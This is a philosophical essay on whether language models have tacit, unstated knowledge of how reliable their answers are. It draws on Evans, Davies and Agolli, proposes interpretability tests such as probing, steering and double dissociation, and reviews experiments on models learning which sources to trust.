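Stich thinks such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally report what they believe when asked, but they cannot report the mismatch. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia can use this to work out where to find an embassy, where to send a petition, or that a friend's quiz answer was wrong. The state that measures the mismatch between the eyes leads only to beliefs about depth.

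Stich's point about reporting cannot settle the matter here, since the dispute is about whether unreported information can be a ground. But it is a reason to be careful when questioning a model. In another of his examples, men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when it had been retouched to enlarge her pupils, though they generally could not say what was different. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if an experimenter had pointed them out, but Stich thinks they would then have begun to form a new belief, not uncovered one they already had. Similarly, asking a model "How sure are you?" may produce a new judgement that was not among its grounds when it answered.

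The point about isolation is more serious. Gareth Evans developed it with an example that Wright (1986) retells in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A rat that gets sick after eating a certain food avoids that food from then on. A person who believes that the food is poisonous might avoid it too, but she might also keep it from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants. The rat's "belief" has only one use, so Evans thought it was just a disposition to avoid the food.

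Evans drew the same conclusion about the rules that fix the meanings of sentences. Speakers seem to use these rules only to work out what sentences mean. Wright suspects that this argument is decisive. He can find no desire that would explain why a speaker uses the rules this way, and nothing else she would do with them if she wanted something different.

Model C's signal looks a lot like the rat's state, since its only use is to control whether the model answers. But one can put Wright's question about desire to a model by changing what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and declining scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering pays when

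*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which is the same as *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

In the 1,000-question example, *p* is 0.93 with the signal and 0.17 without it. If wrong answers lose no points, a model should answer every question to maximize its expected score. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 0.5, so the model should answer only when the signal is present. If a wrong answer loses 20 points, the threshold is 0.95 and the model should decline every question. A model whose signal switches answering on and off would give the same 700 answers under all three penalties. A model that adjusted correctly to the penalty would be combining the signal with a goal, which Evans said the rat could not do.

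A sceptic might also doubt whether an isolated state counts as knowledge at all. Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of a rule of meaning is an underlying state that disposes a speaker to understand sentences in a certain way. Wright objected that one could describe the same dispositions and their causes without saying that any of the states is about meaning. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, sets out three of Wright's criticisms and Martin Davies's replies on Evans's behalf. A sceptic about models could similarly describe the signal as a number that tends to be high before right answers and that causes the model to answer. For Model C, this description leaves nothing out. If a model also used the number correctly with several different penalties, it would be simpler to say that the number represents the chance of being right.

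### Implicit knowledge

Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, replies to Evans by dividing unstated knowledge in two. She calls knowledge implicit if a person cannot put it into words but can still use it as a reason, together with their other beliefs and desires. She reserves "tacit" for states that a person can neither put into words nor use in this way. The ordinary use of "tacit knowledge" is broader and covers any unstated knowledge that underlies a whole family of performances, so a state can be tacit in the ordinary sense and implicit in hers.

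She argues that much of people's knowledge of meaning is implicit. "Young boys and girls like cats" may or may not mean that the girls are young. Speakers who notice this can pause after "boys" to prevent the wrong reading, though they probably couldn't state the rule that makes the sentence ambiguous. Whether they pause depends on what they want to convey and what they think their listeners will assume. A speaker who wanted to mislead could exploit the same ambiguity. So Wright's question about desire has an answer, at least in cases like this.

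Waights Hickman accepts that such knowledge has a limited range, because people use it only in speaking and understanding. Stich had objected that a speaker who implicitly knew a rule of grammar, and also believed that Chomsky was mistaken if that rule held, would still not infer that Chomsky was mistaken. Waights Hickman finds this unsurprising, because the speaker's belief about Chomsky is explicit, and the speaker would have to recognise consciously that the rule holds to connect the two. Many ordinary beliefs are also limited in use. For instance, people often fail to see what follows from their mathematical beliefs, but nobody concludes that they lack those beliefs.

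If she is right, an unstated reliability signal can count as a ground without being available for every purpose. It would be enough for a model to use the signal in several ways, based on its goals and other information. Depending on the task, the model might answer, look something up, or decline to build a long argument on a doubtful fact.

But her argument also depends on the claim that a fact can be someone's reason for acting only if that person knows it. She illustrates this with an example from Jennifer Hornsby. Edmund's mother thinks the ice on a pond is thick, but tries to trick him by saying it is too thin for skating. It really is too thin. Edmund stays off the ice because he believes her, not in response to the fact that it is too thin. Waights Hickman argues that speakers do respond to facts about meaning as reasons, because they choose their words intentionally, and she infers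 that they know these facts.

People disagree about whether a model does anything intentionally, so the argument does not carry over directly. Someone could say that training has built in a separate rule for each combination of signal and penalty, as if the rat had several triggers instead of one. The best evidence against this would be a model that used its signal sensibly in a kind of task it had never been trained on.

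Thomas Nagel suggested a different test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares with psychoanalysis. A patient may deny an unconscious attitude and later recognise it as his own. Nagel thinks unconscious knowledge is real where such recognition is possible, provided the patient does not just infer it from his own behaviour. Stich doubted that speakers could recognise complicated rules of grammar in this way.

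A model's agreement would be very weak evidence by itself, since a model might accept almost any description of its own uncertainty. A stricter version of Nagel's test would give a model true descriptions of its signal for half the questions and false ones for the other half, using cases where the text gave no clue about which were true. If the model accepted mainly the true ones, its recognition would probably depend on the signal. But if steering the signal didn't change which descriptions it accepted, its choices must have depended on something else.

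### Does a ground have to be conscious?

Declan Smithies sets a stricter condition than either Stich or Waights Hickman. In his blog post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Smithies, 2019), he argues that an unconscious state can justify a belief only if the subject can become conscious of what it represents. He rejects integration with reasoning as the test. Suppose a representation of a grammatical rule led a speaker to infer that Chomsky was mistaken, although she was not disposed to judge that the rule held. Smithies thinks the inference would be irrational, and the representation would therefore not be a belief.

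In the comments, Smithies discusses a patient with blindsight, who reports seeing nothing in part of his visual field but can guess reliably what is there. Once the patient learns how good his guesses are, he can reason: "I'm inclined to guess that there is an X. My guesses are usually right. So there is probably an X." Smithies says that this gives the patient knowledge, but that its justification comes entirely from the inclination and the track record, not from the unconscious vision. A reader, Jonathan Najenson, objects that the case may show only that unconscious vision was not evidence until the patient learned that it was reliable.

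A model could reason like the patient if someone told it that 93% of its signalled answers had been right. Its reason for its answer would then be that record, together with the fact that it was inclined to answer. The signal would explain why the record is so good, but it would not be part of the model's reasoning.

Smithies's condition gives no special reason to discount *unstated* knowledge in a model. If models are not conscious, Model D has no grounds either, even though its signal causes it to say "almost certainly". Anyone who thinks Model D might have a ground must already be using a condition that doesn't require consciousness, and could apply that condition to a signal the model never states.

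### A learned check as a ground

Agolli argues more directly that an unstated signal can be a ground. The argument begins with an agent that has learned to check particular steps of its reasoning. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24, and one of its internal states registers whether the last digit of the result matches that of 7 × 4. If the model gets 406, the state shows a mismatch and the model multiplies again. If it gets 408, it keeps the result, and in neither case does any of this appear in the text.

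Agolli sees reason to count such a state among the agent's grounds, because it concerns whether a step succeeded and already guides what the agent does about it. It would be higher-order evidence, which is about whether one's reasoning was sound rather than about the question itself. Someone might exclude it because the agent cannot draw on it when asked whether its answer is justified. Agolli replies that this adds a restriction on what it takes to possess evidence, and that the restriction would need its own defence. A person can have information that is available for one purpose and not another. For example, many typists can type the letter to the left of "J" but cannot say which letter it is.

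Agolli's argument applies only to signals of sound reasoning, and Agolli says that no study has yet measured one. Agolli holds that reliability acquired through training is not enough for possession, so a state that happens to be high when the model is right does not suffice. A signal that reflects a country's fame does not concern any step in the model's reasoning. Even a signal that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones might be high when the model had reached a correct product through two errors that cancelled out.

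Evans would not accept the argument even for the arithmetic check. He objected that isolated states are unavailable for anything except a single task, not only for the subject's assessment of itself. The state that measured the mismatch in Julesz's experiment also carried information and guided what people came to believe, but nobody would say that the mismatch was among their reasons. A learned check therefore seems to need some of the flexibility that Waights Hickman describes before it is a ground. The case for possession would be much better if the model redid the sum when accuracy mattered and accepted a rough result when it needed only an estimate.

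Implicit knowledge would probably not be enough for Sellars. It might supply the recognition of reliability that he required, but not the ability to cite past cases, because a subject cannot cite what she cannot put into words.

### Whether models represent the basis of their answers

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, denies that models have grounds of this sort. Hila allows that they have something like reliabilist justification, since they often pass on information reliably, and a kind of animal knowledge in Sosa's sense. But Hila holds that they lack reflective justification, which requires access to the reasons why a claim is well founded.

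Hila illustrates the difference with transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. One person might accept the theorem that they exist because mathematicians are reliable about such things, while another accepts it because she has followed the proof. Hila thinks that models only transmit what other people have already justified and cannot judge for themselves whether it deserves trust. To do better, a model would have to represent to itself the conditions under which it learned, which Hila says nobody yet knows how to engineer.

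Hila takes the persistence of hallucinations (plausible statements that are false or nonsensical) as evidence for this view. But Model B would say "Bujumbura" even though it contains a signal that is low for that answer. A hallucination shows that a model did not act on information about its reliability, but the model may still contain that information. False statements also count at least as much against the reliability that Hila grants to models as against reflection.

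Hila's idea of a basis includes both the reasons for a claim and the reliability of the way the subject came to accept it. A reliability signal bears only on the second. For example, a model could represent very accurately how reliable its recall of a theorem is without being able to follow the proof.

A successful probe would therefore not be enough for a refutation, especially since Hila already accepts that models contain robust representations of their training data. Suppose a model learns invented facts from two invented almanacs, one usually right and the other often wrong, and later answers questions that mention neither. Researchers would have to find a state that reflected how trustworthy each answer's source was, even among answers that were equally true and equally familiar. The model would have to use that state to decide how much to rely on an answer in new tasks. And when researchers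 changed the state, the model's stated reasons for trusting or doubting the answer would have to change to match.

If the researchers found everything except the change in stated reasons, they would have shown that a model can represent the basis of its own standing, contrary to what Hila says. The model would still fall short of reflective justification as Hila defines it, because it could not give its reasons as premises. Hila also connects reflective knowledge with consciousness. If the awareness it requires has to be conscious, no experiment of this kind could refute the claim.

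### Bootstrapping

Suppose a model checks whether its signal is reliable by reviewing the 700 answers for which the signal was present. It counts each answer as right because the signal was present, so it records 700 successes out of 700, although 50 of the answers were wrong. The record would have been the same if 350 had been wrong, so it is no evidence that the signal works. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

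Simple forms of reliabilism have trouble explaining what is wrong with this reasoning. The model's signalled answers come from a process that is 93% reliable, it can presumably detect the signal accurately, and generalizing from many cases is usually a good way to reason. Each step looks acceptable on its own. Yet the model, unlike Sellars's scientists with their thermometers, could go through all of them without risking an unfavorable result.

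Agolli describes a related way of dismissing criticism. A model warned about its answers on African capitals might reply that its answer is correct, so the warning must be misleading in this case. This reasoning relies on the answer that the warning called into question, and the model could use it to dismiss every such warning, including the accurate ones.

The solution is to compare the signalled answers with the facts. Agolli points out that a model could then cite its track record without bootstrapping, because the record would no longer rest on the disputed outputs. The comparison must be independent, however. Suppose a second model, trained on similar text, marks the 700 answers and shares 40 of the first model's 50 mistakes. If it also accepts all the right answers, it will mark 690 as correct and put the signal's success rate at nearly 99% instead of 93%.

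The record must also cover the kind of answer in question. Agolli requires that the credentials of a learned check withstand the warning. A good record on European capitals does little to counter a warning about African ones, so deciding which answers to count raises the generality problem again.

The signal can make a process more reliable or guard an answer without anyone carrying out this comparison, but someone must carry it out before anyone is entitled to claim that 93% of the signalled answers are right. The model would also need the result for the signal to give it a ground that would satisfy BonJour or Sellars. A developer could put the result in the model's instructions, but the model could apply it to a particular answer only if it could tell whether the signal was present, or knew that it answered only when the signal was present.

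## How could tacit knowledge be told from a pattern in the outputs?

A reliability signal can support an answer only if the model has one, and the model's outputs may not show whether it does. For example, a hand-written list of refusals could imitate Model C's signal. W. V. Quine raised a similar worry about grammar in 1970. Noam Chomsky had explained people's speech by rules that they know but cannot state. Many sets of rules fit the same speech, so Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules people know. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that experiments on a model's internal states can answer Quine's question for language models.

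Tacit knowledge here must be the common cause of a whole family of performances, while a pattern in the outputs can exist without a common cause.

### A language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans, who devised the example of the rat and the poisoned food, also invented a tiny language to show how tacit knowledge could differ from a pattern in the outputs. As Wright presents it, the language has ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald", so there are 100 sentences.

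Ten names and ten predicates can form 100 sentences, each with one name and one predicate. Suppose two people understand all 100. One has learned the sentences one at a time and has 100 separate rules. The other has 20 general rules, one for each name and one for each predicate. Both give the same answer when asked what any sentence means. But Evans thought the first speaker has 100 underlying states and the second has 20. Two of the 20 combine to explain the second speaker's response to any one sentence, and each helps to explain her responses to ten sentences.

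This difference affects how the speakers learn and what they lose. Ten sentences are enough to contain every word in the language, so a speaker with general rules might understand the other 90 the first time she hears them, while the phrasebook speaker has to learn each one. If an illness destroys the rule for "John" in the speaker with general rules, she loses all ten sentences about John. If it destroys her rule for "bald" as well, she loses 19 sentences in total. There is no reason why the phrasebook speaker should lose the same 19 together.

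Wright accepts that evidence of a common cause would be significant. He objects that a theorist need not describe the underlying states as being about meaning, but this disputes only how to describe the common cause. Someone whose outputs merely fit the pattern would still lack that cause.

### Causal systematicity

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general criterion, which he called causal systematicity. It applies to a group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern, such as the ten sentences about John and their meanings. A process is causally systematic relative to that pattern if it has, in Davies's words (quoted by Budding), "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. The same process may not be systematic relative to another pattern.

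A look-up table meets this criterion only if the criterion is read loosely. A table of 100 sentences and their meanings needs a device that finds the right entry, and that device helps to produce every answer. But the pattern requires a common factor specific to the ten sentences about John, and the device is common to all 100.

Davies himself devised a table that is harder to exclude. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on this debate, describes a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, one supplied in effect along the rows and the other down the columns. When the supply to the "John" row fails, she forgets the meanings of all ten sentences about John, as a speaker with general rules would, even though she has no general rule about John.

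Davies thought the problem was that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells, so he added evidence from how a speaker revises her understanding. Suppose the speaker discovers she has been wrong about whom "John" refers to and corrects her understanding of "John is bald". If she has a general rule for "John", her understanding of the other nine sentences containing "John" changes too, whereas the nutrients would leave it unchanged.

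The blog post raises the possibility that some further mechanism could imitate revision as well. Copying each correction along the row would not be enough, because the new meaning of "John is bald" would be wrong in the cell for "John is tall". The mechanism would have to extract what the correction implied about John and combine that with "tall". A mechanism that did this correctly every time would be treating John as a common element, and it's hard to see what more a general rule would need to do.

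The post also questions whether tacit states count as knowledge. A speaker may have no grasp of the rules that a theorist attributes to her, so the post concludes that such states have no place in Sellars's space of reasons. That may be right, because causal systematicity distinguishes a common cause from a list but doesn't show that the subject can use the common cause as a reason. Using it as a reason would require the kind of flexibility that Waights Hickman describes.

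### Can a language model meet the criterion?

Davies thought that neural networks of the usual kind could not. His account of tacit knowledge has three constraints, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs must represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity*: a single mechanism must lead from the various sentences about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from those about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
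- *Syntactic structure*: inputs that are alike in meaning must share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to physical properties of the input rather than to grammar.

Davies held that networks fail the constraint of syntactic structure. They spread each representation over many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so the two may share no property that a common mechanism could respond to. This view puts a network that handles new sentences well in the same class as a look-up table, which can't handle any. That is odd enough to suggest that the constraint is too strict.

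Budding proposes a weaker requirement, under which inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property if the model gives them vectors that are close together and so tends to process them in the same way. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do place related words near one another. But closeness alone is weak evidence of similar processing, because a network can treat neighbouring vectors very differently, as it has to for "The tower is in Paris" and "The tower is not in Paris".

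So the argument depends mostly on the evidence for causal systematicity, which Budding takes from work by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early model. They disrupted the model's internal states until it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored the states piece by piece to find which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. They then edited the weights of such a block so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to other phrasings of the fact and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. A common cause would produce this pattern, whereas editing one memorised sentence would have changed only that sentence.

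Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing method may not locate the state the model normally relies on. An edit might also create a common cause where there was none. The family of performances is also small, consisting of different wordings of one fact, while reliability knowledge about a source would have to connect the model's treatment of many facts.

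### Two models that hedge on the same questions

Suppose two models read passages from ten reference works and answer ten types of question about each, such as populations and river lengths, for a total of 100 questions. Both models answer plainly ("The river is 310 km long") when the passage comes from one of seven works and hedge ("It may be about 310 km") when it comes from one of the other three, so they hedge on the same 30 questions.

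Nobody could tell the list model from the weight model by reading their answers. The list model stores 100 settings, each of which determines whether it hedges on one question. The weight model stores ten weights, one for each source, and hedges whenever a source's weight is below a threshold.

Suppose that one of the three distrusted works is the Harbour Almanac. A researcher repeatedly shows both models that the almanac was right about river lengths, until each stops hedging on that question. In the list model, one setting has changed, and it still hedges on the other 29 questions. In the weight model, the almanac's weight has risen above the threshold, so it also stops hedging on the almanac's other nine questions and now hedges on 20.

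Real models could fall between the two. One might store separate weights for the almanac's geography and its economics, so a correction about rivers might change its answers about mountains but not about prices. That could be sensible if the source is better on some subjects than others. The result would still show a common cause, but for a smaller group of answers.

Joint revision is only one of five tests that should be applied to a supposed reliability signal. Each test rules out a different rival explanation. The order below works best because the early tests don't require interfering with the model, and the later ones would be hard to interpret without them.

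### Added information

The simplest rival explanation is that the signal duplicates information already available from the outputs. A signal that was present whenever the model gave its answer a probability above 0.8 might separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, but an observer who knew the probability would learn nothing more from the signal.

To exclude this, a researcher can compare answers that look the same from outside. In the invented example below, a model gives 200 answers with the same style of wording and the same output probability, and 120 of them are right.

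| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Signal absent | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| All answers | 120 | 80 | 60% |

An observer who has only the outputs can do no better than give every answer a 60% chance of being right. With the signal, she can give 110 of the answers an 82% chance of being right and the other 90 a 33% chance. The signal has an AUROC of 0.75 on these answers, while the outputs have an AUROC of 0.5 because they are alike.

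Agolli has a term for the opposite case. One body of information *screens off* another, in the standard phrase, when the second adds nothing once the first is known. For outputs and a signal, screening would mean:

P(right | outputs, signal) = P(right | outputs)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.60 and the left-hand side is 0.82 or 0.33, so screening fails.

A difference this large among 200 answers is very unlikely to be luck, so long as the researcher fixed the probe beforehand, using other questions. But it could reflect something anybody could see in the questions, such as how famous the countries were. The comparison should also include a classifier that uses only the text of the question and answer. If adding the signal doesn't improve that classifier's predictions, the model may only be encoding which questions are easy.

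Passing this test shows that the model contains the information. Model B, whose signal only a probe can read, would pass as easily as Model C.

### Transfer to new topics

A probe fitted to questions about capitals may have found a cue that works only for capitals. One can check for this by testing the probe, without refitting it, on other subjects such as chemistry and case law. This test corresponds to Evans's evidence from learning, since a speaker with general rules can understand sentences she has never encountered.

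The probes' success on the new topics must again be compared with what the outputs alone can predict. Agolli notes that in one study, output probabilities could account for most of the probes' success on unfamiliar datasets. The part that transferred may have been only the information in those probabilities.

Poor transfer between subjects is harder to interpret. It counts against a single signal for everything, but a model might still have one signal for geography and another for arithmetic. Similarly, the birdwatcher's hesitation over warblers needn't be a coincidence, even if she has no comparable sensitivity about mushrooms.

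### Joint revision

A signal can pass both of those tests and still summarise many separate settings, because the probe adds up thousands of numbers that the model itself may never combine. A researcher can rule this out by correcting the Harbour Almanac's record on rivers and checking whether the model's answers to the other nine questions change, provided the researcher also controls for two other possibilities.

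Repeated corrections might teach a model to hedge less in general. The researcher can check this using the questions tied to the other two distrusted sources, which account for 20 of the original 30 hedges. If the model stops hedging on those questions too, the change was not specific to the almanac.

The change might also spread for reasons unrelated to reliability, as the nutrients did in Davies's grid. To check, the researcher could run a second set of trials in which the model first receives a wrong river length because a user mistyped the almanac's figure. Correcting the typo gives no evidence about the almanac's reliability. If the model's treatment of the other nine questions changes just as much, it was not responding to information about the source.

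Evans's language suggests a further version of the test. Strictly, a theory with general rules needs a twenty-first rule to say how names and predicates combine, and Davies argued that patterns of revision could show whether a speaker has this as a separate rule. The weight model's threshold plays a similar role. If mistakes become more harmful, the threshold should rise, and the model should begin to hedge on the least trusted of the seven remaining sources, then on the next, with new hedges appearing ten at a time. The list model doesn't rank sources, so nothing in it would produce this pattern.

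### Steering

Revision changes a model by giving it new evidence, which may affect many states at once. Steering lets a researcher change one state while keeping the evidence fixed. This rules out the possibility that the signal varies with the model's behavior only because something else controls both.

In the weight model, lowering one trusted source's weight should make the model hedge on that source's ten questions and leave its answers to the other 90 unchanged. In the list model, lowering one setting should affect only one question. A push of the same size in a random direction should have no such effect in either model. Meng and colleagues measured the corresponding effects of their edits, namely how far a change spread to related prompts and how far it spared unrelated ones.

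The researcher should also check that the push doesn't change the model's underlying answers. If the model hedges and also gives a different river length, the push may have damaged its grasp of the passage, and that damage could have caused the hedging.

A thought experiment in Heal's *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) gives a deeper reason to separate the signal from the process that yields the answer. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart inside her and unknowingly runs experiments on it to predict other people's heart rates. Her predictions depend on the heart's size, layout and muscle tone. If one of these features changed, a whole group of predictions would change together while others stayed the same, just as if she had altered one statement in a theory. Heal argues that on Davies's account she would count as having a tacit theory of hearts, even though she has only a heart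 to experiment on and no theory.

A model's strength of recall could resemble the spare heart. Strong recall tends to go with right answers, and weakening it would change many answers together, but strong recall may simply be what makes the model reliable. To show that the model has information *about* its reliability, a researcher would want to find that the same state also affects something else, such as whether the model looks the capital up, while the recalled answer stays the same.

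A negative result from steering is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Budding points out that networks often do the same work in several layers, so a model could make up for a change in one of them.

### Double dissociation

A model that passes all four tests has a signal and uses it, but it might also be able to report the signal. Showing that the signal is unstated therefore requires examining the model's self-assessment as well. A mismatch between its behavior and its self-assessment is not enough because, as Agolli observes, a model might assert a conclusion and then deny that its analysis justifies it merely because it received two different prompts.

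Agolli borrows a better test from neuropsychology, where researchers use a pattern called double dissociation as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Suppose that a model reaches a conclusion and a reviewer warns that its reasoning was probably faulty. The researcher makes two changes, one at a time:

1. She alters the signal and leaves the warning and the reviewer's record as they were. The model keeps more or fewer of its conclusions, but its self-assessment stays the same.
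2. She alters the reviewer's record and leaves the signal as it was. The self-assessment changes, but where the signal is strong, the model goes on keeping its conclusions.

With invented figures for 100 conclusions, the results could look like this:

| Signal | Accuracy of the reviewer's past warnings | Conclusions kept | Conclusions the model calls justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 85 | 20 |
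| Weak | 90% | 15 | 20 |
| Strong | 50% | 85 | 70 |

The test needs both changes. The top two rows alone could also mean that the self-assessment depends on the same signal but is harder to change, or that the model always calls about 20 conclusions in 100 justified. The bottom row shows that the self-assessment can change a lot when it receives evidence it can use. The test therefore rules out the explanation that the model makes a single judgement and expresses it inconsistently.

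Agolli adds that the two states should also affect the model's behavior after the questioning. The model should use the conclusion it kept as a premise in later work, and the adverse self-assessment should affect how it qualifies its report or whether it requests a check. Otherwise there is little reason to regard the two states as attitudes of one agent.

Model D would fail this test because steering its signal also changes its statements about its answer. It could still have reliability knowledge, but that knowledge would not be unstated.

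### Do token probabilities count as encoded or as output?

Token probabilities are unstated in that most users never see them. Agolli treats a confidence measure built from them as an example of an internal signal.

But these probabilities are also closely tied to the model's outputs. If software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, a user can estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.91 will produce it about 91 times in 100. The user would learn about the pattern of the model's outputs without examining its internal states.

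A test for added information should count the model's probabilities as part of its output, because otherwise almost any real model would probably pass. The test should also add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model has a 0.50 chance of opening with "Canberra" and a 0.45 chance of writing "It's Canberra". Its chance of answering Canberra is 0.95, and a signal that seemed to improve on the 0.50 figure might only be correcting for the split between wordings.

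The probability a model assigns to a token cannot itself affect what the model writes after that token, because the software passes on only the chosen token. But through attention, later positions can draw on earlier internal states, including many of those from which the model computed the probability. If one of these states both raises the probability of "Canberra" and leads the model to skip a search two sentences later, it is a common cause of the kind Davies had in mind. The probability would then be a visible effect of that state.

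This also means that adjusting the probabilities after the last layer cannot show whether a model uses them as information about reliability. Raising the temperature setting, for example, makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear, so the model's answers become more varied, but its internal states play no part in that change.

### Sound reasoning or right answers?

A signal that passes these tests may still track only whether answers are right, but Agolli's argument about higher-order evidence applies only to signals of sound reasoning. Reasoning is sound in Agolli's sense if it responds competently to the information it starts from, even if that information is misleading. For example, a navigator who correctly reads a misprinted chart has reasoned soundly but will still end up in the wrong place.

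The two kinds of signal are hard to tell apart because sound reasoning usually leads to right answers. Among 1,000 invented answers, the numbers might be as follows:

| Reasoning | Answer | Number of answers | Signal of correctness | Signal of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 600 | High | High |
| Sound, from misleading information | Wrong | 20 | Low | High |
| Faulty, but lucky | Right | 30 | High | Low |
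| Faulty | Wrong | 350 | Low | Low |

A perfect signal of whether answers are correct would match the soundness of the reasoning in 950 cases out of 1,000. Someone who tested it on an ordinary sample could easily conclude that it detected sound reasoning, although it would be wrong about the reasoning in the other 50 cases. Agolli therefore recommends building a set of problems with many wrong answers reached by sound reasoning and many right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

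Wrong answers reached by competent reasoning from misleading information may do little to distinguish a signal of correctness from a signal of soundness. If nothing in the model reveals that the information is misleading, nothing will lower the correctness signal, so both signals will be high. If something does reveal it, continuing to reason from that information is arguably not competent. Either way, the result would be hard to interpret.

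Testing right answers reached by faulty reasoning avoids this difficulty. For example, a researcher could give the model working for 12 × 12, which it can presumably recall without calculating. The working could say that 12 × 10 is 130 and 12 × 2 is 14, for a total of 144. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel. A signal that tracks whether the answer is correct should stay high, because the model can recognise the right answer without the working, while a signal that tracks whether the reasoning is sound should fall. The result would be more convincing if the signal also fell for such errors in working the model had produced itself, because a response to supplied errors might only show that the model can detect mistakes in text it is given.

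## Do models learn which sources are reliable without being told?

The model that distrusted the Harbour Almanac was imaginary, but researchers have run similar experiments on real ones. They give a model evidence that one source is usually right and another usually wrong, without telling it which is which, and check whether it treats the two differently. Whether a model learns which sources are reliable is a separate question from whether it has signals about its own answers. But nearly everything a model outputs derives from some source, so a model that learned more from the better sources would give better answers, and the answers wouldn't show why.

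### Definitions with random marks

The cleanest case is artificial. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases, so a question might read "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Separate documents defined the aliases, as in "kvtrop xyz Cleopatra". Here "kvtrop" stands for one of two random six-character marks, which played the part of two sources. (The marks in this example are invented.)

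They then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two rounds.

1. The first round mixed definitions with questions and answers. About 1,000 people had definitions with the reliable mark, and the answers always fitted the definition. Another 1,000 had definitions with the unreliable mark, and the answers never fitted. For example, "mzlqad abc Socrates" might accompany answers that place abc in the United Kingdom. No document explained the marks.
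2. The second round contained only definitions, 320 with each mark, for people and aliases the model had not met in the first round. It included no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the marks differently.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It did better on those with the reliable mark, so it had learned more about bgn from "kvtrop bgn Darwin" than about qwe from "mzlqad qwe Curie". It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned something about how to learn from training that wasn't designed to teach it that.

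The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions, each with new aliases, marks and groupings of people. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size. The researchers also found it in Llama 2 7B and in an image classifier. But all of these models are small or long superseded, and the researchers note that they used only toy data.

### Distrust or negation?

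A mark that appears only on false statements works much like the words "is not". The model may have learned to read "mzlqad abc Socrates" as "abc isn't Socrates", in which case it learned the meaning of a word rather than the reliability of a source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this reading, and two of their results count against it, though neither is decisive.

They varied how often each mark was right. When both marks were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers. As the marks became more informative, the difference between their effects on the model grew. This gradual change fits the idea that the model treated the marks as signs of reliability better than the idea that it read one as "is not", because reliability comes in degrees. However, a model that had only half learned "is not" might show the same pattern.

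They also skipped the first round and trained a model on new definitions that used the words "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested directly on the person's name, but not when tested on attributes such as nationality. The random marks had affected answers to both kinds of question, so negation alone probably doesn't explain their effect.

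When the marks kept to their roles 95% of the time, the model absorbed definitions that had the reliable mark but didn't fit the answers more than definitions that had the unreliable mark but did fit them. This looks less like good judgement, because the mark's general record outweighed the evidence about the particular alias, as if someone had trusted a good newspaper over several plain facts that contradicted it.

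The second round also included definitions with a mark the model had never seen. When asked directly for names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable mark, even though a source with a good record should be more credible than an unknown one. This result has no agreed explanation, and the order reversed when the researchers combined the two rounds into one. The contrast between the reliable and unreliable marks still holds, but it is less clear that the model had learned to trust the reliable one.

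### Where the information is

If the model had a reliability signal for each alias, a probe might find it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted probes to the model's internal states while it answered questions about aliases from the first round. The probes could not identify which mark an alias's definition had carried, or even whether it had carried one. They succeeded only when the researchers put the alias before the mark ("xyz kvtrop Cleopatra"). Both word orders produced implicit meta-learning, so the effect does not seem to require a state that a probe can detect when the model answers.

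A failed probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the mark, since a simple classifier could miss it. Training on any text shifts the weights in some direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first round of training, the shift from a new definition was closer in direction to the shift from the correct answers about that person when the definition had the reliable mark. Learning a definition with that mark would therefore also improve the answers. On this account, the information about reliability is in how the weights respond to new text. Alternatively, the model may store definitions with different marks in different places and retrieve mainly from the place that holds the reliable ones. The researchers regard neither account as established.

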